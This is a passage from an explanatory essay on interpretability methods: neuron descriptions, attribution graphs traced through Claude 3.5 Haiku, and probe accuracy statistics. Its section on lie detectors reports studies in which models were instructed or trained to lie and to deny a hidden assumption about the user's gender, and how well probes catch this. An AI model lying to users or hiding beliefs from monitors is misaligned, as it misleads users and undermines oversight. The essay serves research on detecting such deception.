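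The essay divided researchers. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputed Cammarata's view.

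Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire later studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, a second model judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is close to feature visualization in words, except that the strong activation tests an explanation that has already been written.

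Random text is an easy comparison, and a judge with 95% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the passages it picks if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. It would pick 95 passages correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about 16% of its picks would be right. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, although they found that most have a single function or one that matters far more than the others.

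Even if every neuron had a clear description, explaining one prediction might require a great many of those descriptions. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group that posts on the forum LessWrong as inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in tests of 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The group has not yet published its planned test of Cammarata's 90% figure.

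*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study that appeared in November, looks at what neurons do to the output as well as what activates them. It describes a neuron in a Llama model that raises the probability of the word "John" for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

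Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This doesn't contradict the finding about BERT, because a neuron that adds one concept at a time can still activate on inputs that seem unrelated. It suggests that researchers who relied on top examples were studying what activates a neuron, which is harder to interpret than what the neuron contributes.

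Single neurons may be less useful for explaining older image networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with principal components, which are combinations of neurons that capture most of the variation in activations. The neurons reflected what the network does less well and made less sense to people. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion in InceptionV1 to its architecture, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret after the architecture was changed, compared with almost none before. AlexNet may have similar problems, but the comparison with principal components doesn't test that.

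Neurons can be useful even when their descriptions are incomplete. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for detecting harmful text by looking at their top-activating passages, their automated descriptions and their effects on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

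## One prompt traced through a model: the Dallas and Austin attribution graph

Feature visualizations and top examples describe one unit at a time, so they can't show how a network gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method for tracing this process on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The second paper's introductory example is an attribution graph of how the model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas.

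### Replacing the neurons

Claude is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it in two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use neurons to process each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues replaced these neurons with features that they expected to be easier to interpret, because they thought that most of the neurons were polysemantic, the view that Cammarata disputed in 2026.

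To find the features, they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers. Each feature reads a token's numbers at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. If *x*ₖ stands for the numbers at layer *k*, the activations of the features there are

*a*ₖ = JumpReLU(*E*ₖ*x*ₖ),

where *E*ₖ is a table of learned weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer *k* combines the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

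*ŷ*ₖ = *D*₁ₖ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₖ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₖₖ*a*ₖ.

Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the real output, plus a penalty on active features. Because of the penalty, nearly all features are zero on any given token. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

### From features to a graph

With a trained transcoder, the researchers can make a graph for any prompt:

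1. They run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They then treat these patterns as constants, along with the factors the model uses to rescale its numbers.
2. They compare the transcoder's output with the real MLP output and add the difference back as an error term. If the real value is 5.0 and the transcoder gives 4.2, the error term is 0.8. The rebuilt model, called the local replacement model, then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
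3. They compute how much each feature, input token and error term contributes to each later feature and to the output. These contributions are the edges of the graph.
4. They prune the graph by removing nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. They read examples of text that activates each remaining feature, label the feature, and group features that play a similar role into "supernodes".

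The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the value

*A* = *a*ₛ*w*,

where *a*ₛ is the activation of the source and *w* is the weight of the connection. Freezing the attention patterns makes this simple formula possible, because the input to each feature is then just the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose that a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature. It contributes 2. If a "state" feature contributes 0.5 and an error term 0.3, the total is 2.8, and "Dallas" accounts for about 71% of it.

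To decide what to prune, Ameisen and colleagues also count influence that passes through other nodes. They take the absolute values of the edges, rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, and put them in a matrix *A*. Then *A*² gives the influence along paths of two edges, *A*³ along paths of three, and the total is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. If a "say Austin" node gets 10% of its input directly from "Dallas" and 60% from "Texas", and "Texas" gets 70% of its input from "Dallas", the total influence of "Dallas" is 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.70, or 52%. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behavior explained by about 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

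The researchers grouped the nodes by hand, because no automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. This step takes judgement. In the Dallas graph, one feature in the "Texas" group responds to text about the state's law and government. The researchers put a feature that activates on central Texas landmarks in the "say Austin" group because it strongly raises the probability of the word "Austin".

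### The path through Texas

The prompt reads "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Haiku assigns a 98% probability to "Austin" as the next word. The model might have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it might have memorized a similar sentence during training.

Lindsey and colleagues concluded from the graph that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. In the two-step path, the "Dallas" features, with some help from features for the word "state", activate the "Texas" group. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. Together, "Texas" and "say a capital" raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through the "say Austin" group. The shortcut is an edge that runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Earlier studies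 of other models had also found two-step recall in some cases but not all.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers intervened on the real model to test whether it works the same way. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting each feature to −2 times its normal activation. When they inhibited "Dallas", the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups weakened, while "say a capital" hardly changed. The model then gave other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. When they inhibited "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin" weakened, while "Texas" hardly changed. The researchers could therefore disrupt either the model's information about the state or the instruction to name a capital without removing the other.

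To replace the state, the researchers first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports five such swaps, all with the "Texas" features at −2 times their normal activation.

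| City in the second prompt | Features added | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These results are hard to explain if the model used only a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, because the word "Dallas" was still in the prompt. General disruption cannot explain them either, since a damaged model would be unlikely to produce the right capital five times.

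However, the swaps don't show how much the model normally relies on the path through Texas. Setting a group to −2 times its activation does more than switch it off. In the example with made-up numbers, a contribution of 2 becomes −4, which may be enough to cancel the shortcut as well. Setting "Texas" to zero would better measure its usual share. The features for places outside the United States also needed four times the strength of those for states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest these features may fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

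It's also possible that strong "California" features promote "Sacramento" whatever the question. The inhibition tests count against this, because the model stopped naming capitals when the researchers inhibited "say a capital". A more direct test would be to ask for the largest city in the state containing Dallas and make the same swap. If "California" only identifies the state, the answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles.

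### Comparison with a golden event

Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope and call their examples "existence proofs". The Dallas graph resembles a golden event because several findings about a single case have to fit together, though they don't mention golden events. As with the omega-minus photograph, the interpretation could have failed at several points, for instance if inhibiting "Dallas" had left "Texas" unchanged, or if adding "California" had produced "Los Angeles".

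The labels are the main weakness compared with the omega-minus, because nobody has an independent list of the concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring the interventions' effects, so they couldn't rename a group to suit the result, but they could still have misread a feature from the start.

Ameisen and colleagues were able to check their feature labels in one area, addition. They ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. This showed that many of the labels they had based on examples of text were wrong. For instance, they had mistaken a feature that detects adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 for a feature that detects any sum ending in 5. Both readings fit a text in which a 5 comes next. Researchers can't list every input about Texas, so they can't check the "Texas" features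 in the same way.

Interventions, however, let researchers rerun the same prompt with part of the model's computation changed, whereas Anderson couldn't send the same cosmic ray through his chamber again without the lead plate. They give a single case the kind of control that physicists in the logic tradition valued. The objection that anything can happen once is also weaker here, since the same prompt produces the same activations each time. If the Dallas graph is wrong, the likely cause is a mistake in the method or the interpretation, which repeating the run won't reveal.

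Some intervention results do not test the graph. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the model's activations fixed up to a chosen layer. Up to that layer, the direct effects on other features have to match the graph because the calculation is the same, so the prediction can fail only after it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answer as their most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so the size of an effect is less informative than its direction.

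Some predictions failed. On the problem 36 + 59, Haiku's graph shows one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. This contradicts the explanation of the wrong digit, though the results still support separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size.

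The graphs are most useful when the answer alone doesn't reveal how the model reached it. In one set of three prompts, Haiku wrote the digit 8 at the same point in its working, so a test that scored only that digit would have treated the three cases as the same. In the first, the graph shows Haiku computing the square root of 0.64. In the second, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, and the graph contains no sign of a calculation, which suggests a guess. In the third, the user had proposed 4 as the final answer, and the graph shows Haiku working backward from it, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's proposed answer, the model's working changed to match it.

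A graph can also contradict what researchers expected. Lindsey and colleagues assumed that Haiku chose its rhymes when it reached the end of a line. But in a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there raised the probability of "habit" to 95%. The researchers were not looking for this result, just as Anderson was not looking for the positron. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they studied, so this may not be how the model usually writes verse.

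### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and call the examples a biased sample. Another group might have arrived at a different fraction, because whether an insight is satisfying is a matter of judgement.

A low success rate doesn't make the Dallas result less likely to be true. Blackett's eight tracks showed that nitrogen nuclei can break up, although nearly all his other tracks showed no breakup. But the low rate limits what can be concluded from the examples about the model as a whole. The paper states that Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate steps, and selected successes can't establish that. The three-quarters of attempts that failed also aren't a random sample, because the method works badly on particular kinds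 of computation. Any mechanism that depends on those kinds will be missing from the published cases.

One source of failure is the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well it can replace the real MLP layers without error terms. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose transcoder was less accurate, with a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the smaller model.

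The error terms close this gap for the prompt under study, but researchers can't interpret them or trace them back to earlier features. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens by way of features, and the rest came from error terms. When Haiku refused a disguised request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't tell why it had refused.

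The replacement model could match the original's output perfectly and still work differently, so Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The differences grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test, they compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with how much the second changed when they switched off the first. The rank correlation was 0.72. So the graphs are good guides to which features matter, but less reliable over long chains.

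The cross-layer design adds its own distortion. With a separate transcoder for each layer of the 18-layer model, a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features of the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. If the real model has this loop, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

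Freezing the attention patterns also means that the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" without showing how the model picked out that word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

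The graphs also show only active features, but a feature can matter because something has switched it off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer. These are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers have to add the inactive features by hand, so they must already suspect that those features are involved.

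The published diagrams are much simpler than the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behavior the simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but obvious parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about mathematics. The six labelled groups in the Dallas example are therefore a selection from a graph that only partly describes the model.

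### Later versions of the method

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published in July 2025 by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, addressed part of the attention problem. An attention layer contains many heads, and each head gives every earlier token a score that helps determine how much information to take from it. The paper splits these scores into contributions from pairs of features, one on the token receiving the information and one on the token supplying it. If the two features have activations *a* and *b* and directions *f* and *g*, the pair contributes *ab*(*f*ᵀ*Wg*), where *W* is a table of weights belonging to the head.

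They applied this to the two failed examples, again in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the relevant heads attended to names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the first "Sally" in these heads, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted other typical aunts' names. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to "correct answer" features on the options. The researchers could change the model's choice by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option. The earlier paper offered a guess at this kind of mechanism but no way to test it.

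For the new method, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which break up the activations at each layer into features but don't imitate the MLP computation. As a result, the edges that pass through MLP layers are no longer exactly linear and may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt. The method also doesn't automatically show why an attention head ignored the other tokens. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) has since presented another way to trace why each head attends where it does on a given prompt.

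Other groups have repeated the original method on small open models, including Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-2. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors, from five organizations, report in a joint review that these replications reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, but they had some gaps and uninterpretable parts. In many cases, error terms still blocked the path the researchers wanted to follow.

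The review also qualifies the account of addition. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a spiral and add them with operations like those of trigonometry. The attribution graphs look different, showing a table of separate features for combinations of digits. According to the review, training a transcoder preserves information but not necessarily its geometry, so the transcoder may break one regular structure into many pieces. The intervention results still stand, but the table may come partly from the transcoder. The review describes a graph as an "execution trace", a record of how the model handled one input, so a graph alone doesn't show whether the same mechanism handles other inputs.

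Researchers have also adapted the graphs to other kinds of models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses them to show only the differences between a reasoning model's computation and that of the model it was built from. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends them to models that process both images and text, but still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. Some researchers are trying to automate that step, for example by clustering features into supernodes.

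*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to models that generate images and tests whether the edges help researchers choose better interventions. The aim was to correct a model's default color for an object without destroying the object. Interventions on features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than interventions on features chosen because they were active at the same time. On one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph-based intervention still destroyed a third of the objects.

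## Probe accuracy across a labelled dataset

Probing is the interpretability method closest to a counting experiment. Researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations, and score it over thousands of inputs. Unlike an attribution graph, the score doesn't describe how the model handled a particular prompt.

### Training and scoring a probe

A probing experiment involves two models, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains. Training of the original model is already finished, and researchers only use it to produce activations. They then train the probe, a separate and much smaller model, on those activations and a set of labels. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

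*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If *h* is (2, −1), *w* is (1.5, 0.5) and *b* is −1, then *w*·*h* + *b* is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and *p* = σ(1.5), or about 0.82. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for examples labelled "yes" and close to 0 for those labelled "no". The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers often take this direction to be the model's representation of the property.

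Suppose a lie-detecting probe scores three lies at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three lies and wrongly flags one honest answer, so its accuracy is four out of six. The true-positive rate is the share of lies caught (two-thirds), and the false-positive rate is the share of honest answers flagged (one-third). Researchers often fix the false-positive rate at a low value, such as 1%, and report the true-positive rate at that value.

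AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In the example, the lie has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5. If every score fell by 0.3, the AUROC would stay the same, but the old threshold would catch only one lie. A probe can therefore rank examples well and still classify them poorly at a given threshold.

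### A test of lie detectors

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tests two probes on models that lied because of their instructions and on models that lied because of their training. The paper defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes is false.

For the first kind of lying, they built a dataset called Varied Deception from trivia questions. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under neutral instructions, which they took as evidence that it knew the answer. They then asked each question twice, once with instructions that encouraged honesty and once with instructions that led the model to lie. The test set has about 5,000 examples and uses 64 sets of instructions of each kind. They tuned the detectors on different questions and instructions from those in the test set.

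The Apollo probe follows a 2025 design by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. Its training examples are true statements with the last five words missing, preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive. To score a reply, the researchers average the probe's output over the reply's tokens. For their own Did-You-Lie probe, they instead ask the model whether it lied in its last message and apply the probe to the activations at its "yes" or "no". They set each probe's threshold so that 1% of replies to a collection of ordinary instructions would exceed it.

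They compared the probes with two other detectors. One is a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to 50 unrelated questions asked after the suspected lie. The other is a second language model that reads the transcript, including the reasoning the first model writes before it answers, and judges whether the first model lied.

Across 31 open models, the median balanced accuracy on Varied Deception was 0.84 for the Apollo probe and 0.82 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deceptive answers correctly flagged and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so random guessing gives 0.5. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

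The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something. One kind, for example, assumes the user is female and adapts its answers accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To check that such models made the same assumption in new cases, the researchers asked for things like French translations in which word endings depend on the speaker's gender. Models trained from one base model made the expected assumption in 60% of these cases, and those trained from the other did so in 78%. The lie-detection test included control questions about things the models had not been trained to hide, such as whether they knew the user's age.

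| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times out of four, but its threshold was now in the wrong place. If its false-positive rate had stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only about 5% of the lies.

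To find out why the scores fell, the researchers gave an ordinary model written instructions to keep the same secret about gender. The Apollo probe again did no better than guessing, so it could not detect this kind of lie even in a model without the special training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its decline. The judge that read the model's reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

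Cooney and colleagues also found a mistake in the best-known earlier result, the Apollo Research group's report that its probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate. The published method averages the scores within each reply and then finds the threshold that 1% of replies exceed. The released code instead took the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled over all replies. Correcting this lowered the true-positive rate on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

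*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers probes for detecting cyber misuse, also reports that shifts to unfamiliar data remain difficult for both probes and classifiers based on language models.

### What the probe can learn by itself

A high score may reflect what the probe has learned from the labels more than what the model represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018.

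For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and used that label wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. Because the labels follow no pattern, a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

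| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is almost as good at memorizing arbitrary labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

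Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe for that task just memorizes each word's label. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences, and honesty applies to at least a whole sentence.

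Researchers can adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in AUROC by 0.284 on average for one model and 0.263 for another, so they were detecting more than position.

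### Information the model doesn't use

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may never use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from BERT's activations and measured the effect on its predictions. They found no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

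Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a mathematical reason why a probe can find a direction that the model ignores. They studied linear probes that predict a number. The activations can be divided into uncorrelated directions, and the probe's weight on each is

*w* = *c*/(*s*² + *λ*/*n*),

where *c* is the direction's covariance with the target (how much the two vary together), *s*² is its variance, *n* is the number of examples and *λ* is the strength of a penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe has no penalty, so *λ* is zero.

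Suppose the target has a variance of 1, and a direction related to it has a variance of 4 and a covariance with the target of 1. An ordinary probe gives this direction a weight of 0.25. A second direction is unrelated to the target and has a variance of only 0.0001. In a sample of 8,000 examples, chance alone would typically give it a covariance with the target of about 0.0001, and dividing by the variance gives a weight of about 1, four times that of the related direction. With *λ* = 10,000, the weights fall to about 0.19 for the related direction and 0.0001 for the unrelated one.

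The group tested this on Llama-2-7B, an open language model, with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". The probes predicted the person's birth year from the activations at the end of the name. The researchers then ran the model on the name of someone born in, for example, the 1920s, and replaced the part of the activations along the probe's direction with the value from someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move toward the 1980s.

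| Direction | Error in predicting the birth year | Error after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Both columns show mean squared errors, but on different scales. The error in the second column is also 13.7 without any intervention, so changing the direction found by the most accurate probe had no effect. The probe with the penalty was less accurate, but changing its direction gave the researchers about half the control they were looking for. That direction was also within 26 degrees of the one trained on interventions, while the ordinary probe's direction was almost at right angles to it.

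Testing on new names would have revealed the ordinary probe's problem here, because its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on examples it hadn't seen. But the same check didn't reveal the problem in a small transformer that the group also studied. The ordinary probe predicted new examples there about ten times as accurately as the probe with the penalty, yet interventions along its direction still had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues chose the size of the penalty from the results of interventions, so a researcher who has only labels can't simply copy their solution. Their theory also doesn't cover the yes-or-no probes that most researchers use.

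A low score can also mislead. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts squares and rectangles. In the final layers, probes read the total from the activations at an object's position with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different total didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly at the same positions, yet the replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2.

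Whether this matters depends on what the probe is for. A lie detector can be useful even if it responds to something the model doesn't use, as long as that thing reliably accompanies lying. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" of using probes as one auditing tool among several from a "strong hope" of making confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the strong hope far out of reach for current methods.

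### Probes on untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for their number. If a researcher tests 1,000 locations and accepts any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, about 50 will pass even if none of them responds to the pictures.

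Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has similar problems. They set BERT's weights to random values, so that it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of the activations correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, and a probe predicted the review's sentiment better than chance. They also cite other researchers who have obtained plausible heat maps, features and circuits from networks with random weights.

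The probe result is less strange than the salmon result, because the probe detects information that is really in the activations. A random network scrambles its input, but different words still produce different activations, and a probe can learn which patterns go with words like "awful". It would be a mistake to conclude that training had put that information there.

Méloux and colleagues propose testing every finding against random networks:

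1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Make *B* copies of the network with random weights, apply the same method to each and record the scores.
3. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network. If there are *k* of them, the *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1).

The random networks measure the background, much as the time shifts did for LIGO, and the added 1 again prevents a probability of zero. With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network must score higher than all 20 to pass the usual 5% threshold, since even one copy scoring as well would raise the *p*-value to 0.095.

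With 20 copies and 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. None passed this test, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. A reader who saw only the comparison with guessing would have accepted all of these results.

Shuffling the labels would not have been enough. A probe trained on shuffled film-review labels should do no better than guessing on new reviews, even on a random network, so that network's score on the real labels would still look like a discovery. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports this problem in networks that solve physics equations. Every concept it tested passed the shuffling test easily, because the concepts vary smoothly over space and shuffling destroys the smoothness. The study therefore compares each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other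 equations, and counts a score only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of those networks' scores.

Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar", and they also propose a broader remedy. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network and to state three things before looking for one: which questions about the network it should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation *e* is then the one with the smallest average error,

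*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(true answer to *q*, answer given by *e*),

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. If several different explanations do equally well, the data can't decide between them, and the group thinks this is the main reason for unreliable findings. Researchers should then ask questions that separate the rivals, and report how uncertain the choice remains. The birth-year probes are a good illustration. Very different directions predicted the year, and intervening on them showed which ones the model used. The group presents this framework as tentative, and it doesn't yet tell researchers which sets of questions will single out one explanation.

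### When real cases are rare

Suppose a probe passes all these tests, catches 99% of real cases and has a false-positive rate of 1%. If only one interaction in 10,000 is a real case, most of its alarms will still be false, as with a detector looking for a rare particle. In a million interactions, it catches 99 of the 100 real cases and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are right. In general, if a fraction *π* of cases is real, the true-positive rate is *t* and the false-positive rate is *f*, the share of correct alarms is

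*πt*/(*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

On a test set in which half the examples are real cases, the same probe would be right 99% of the time it fired. The AUROC and the two rates do not show this difference because they do not depend on how common real cases are. Plain accuracy is even worse, because a detector that never fires is 99.99% accurate when one case in 10,000 is real.

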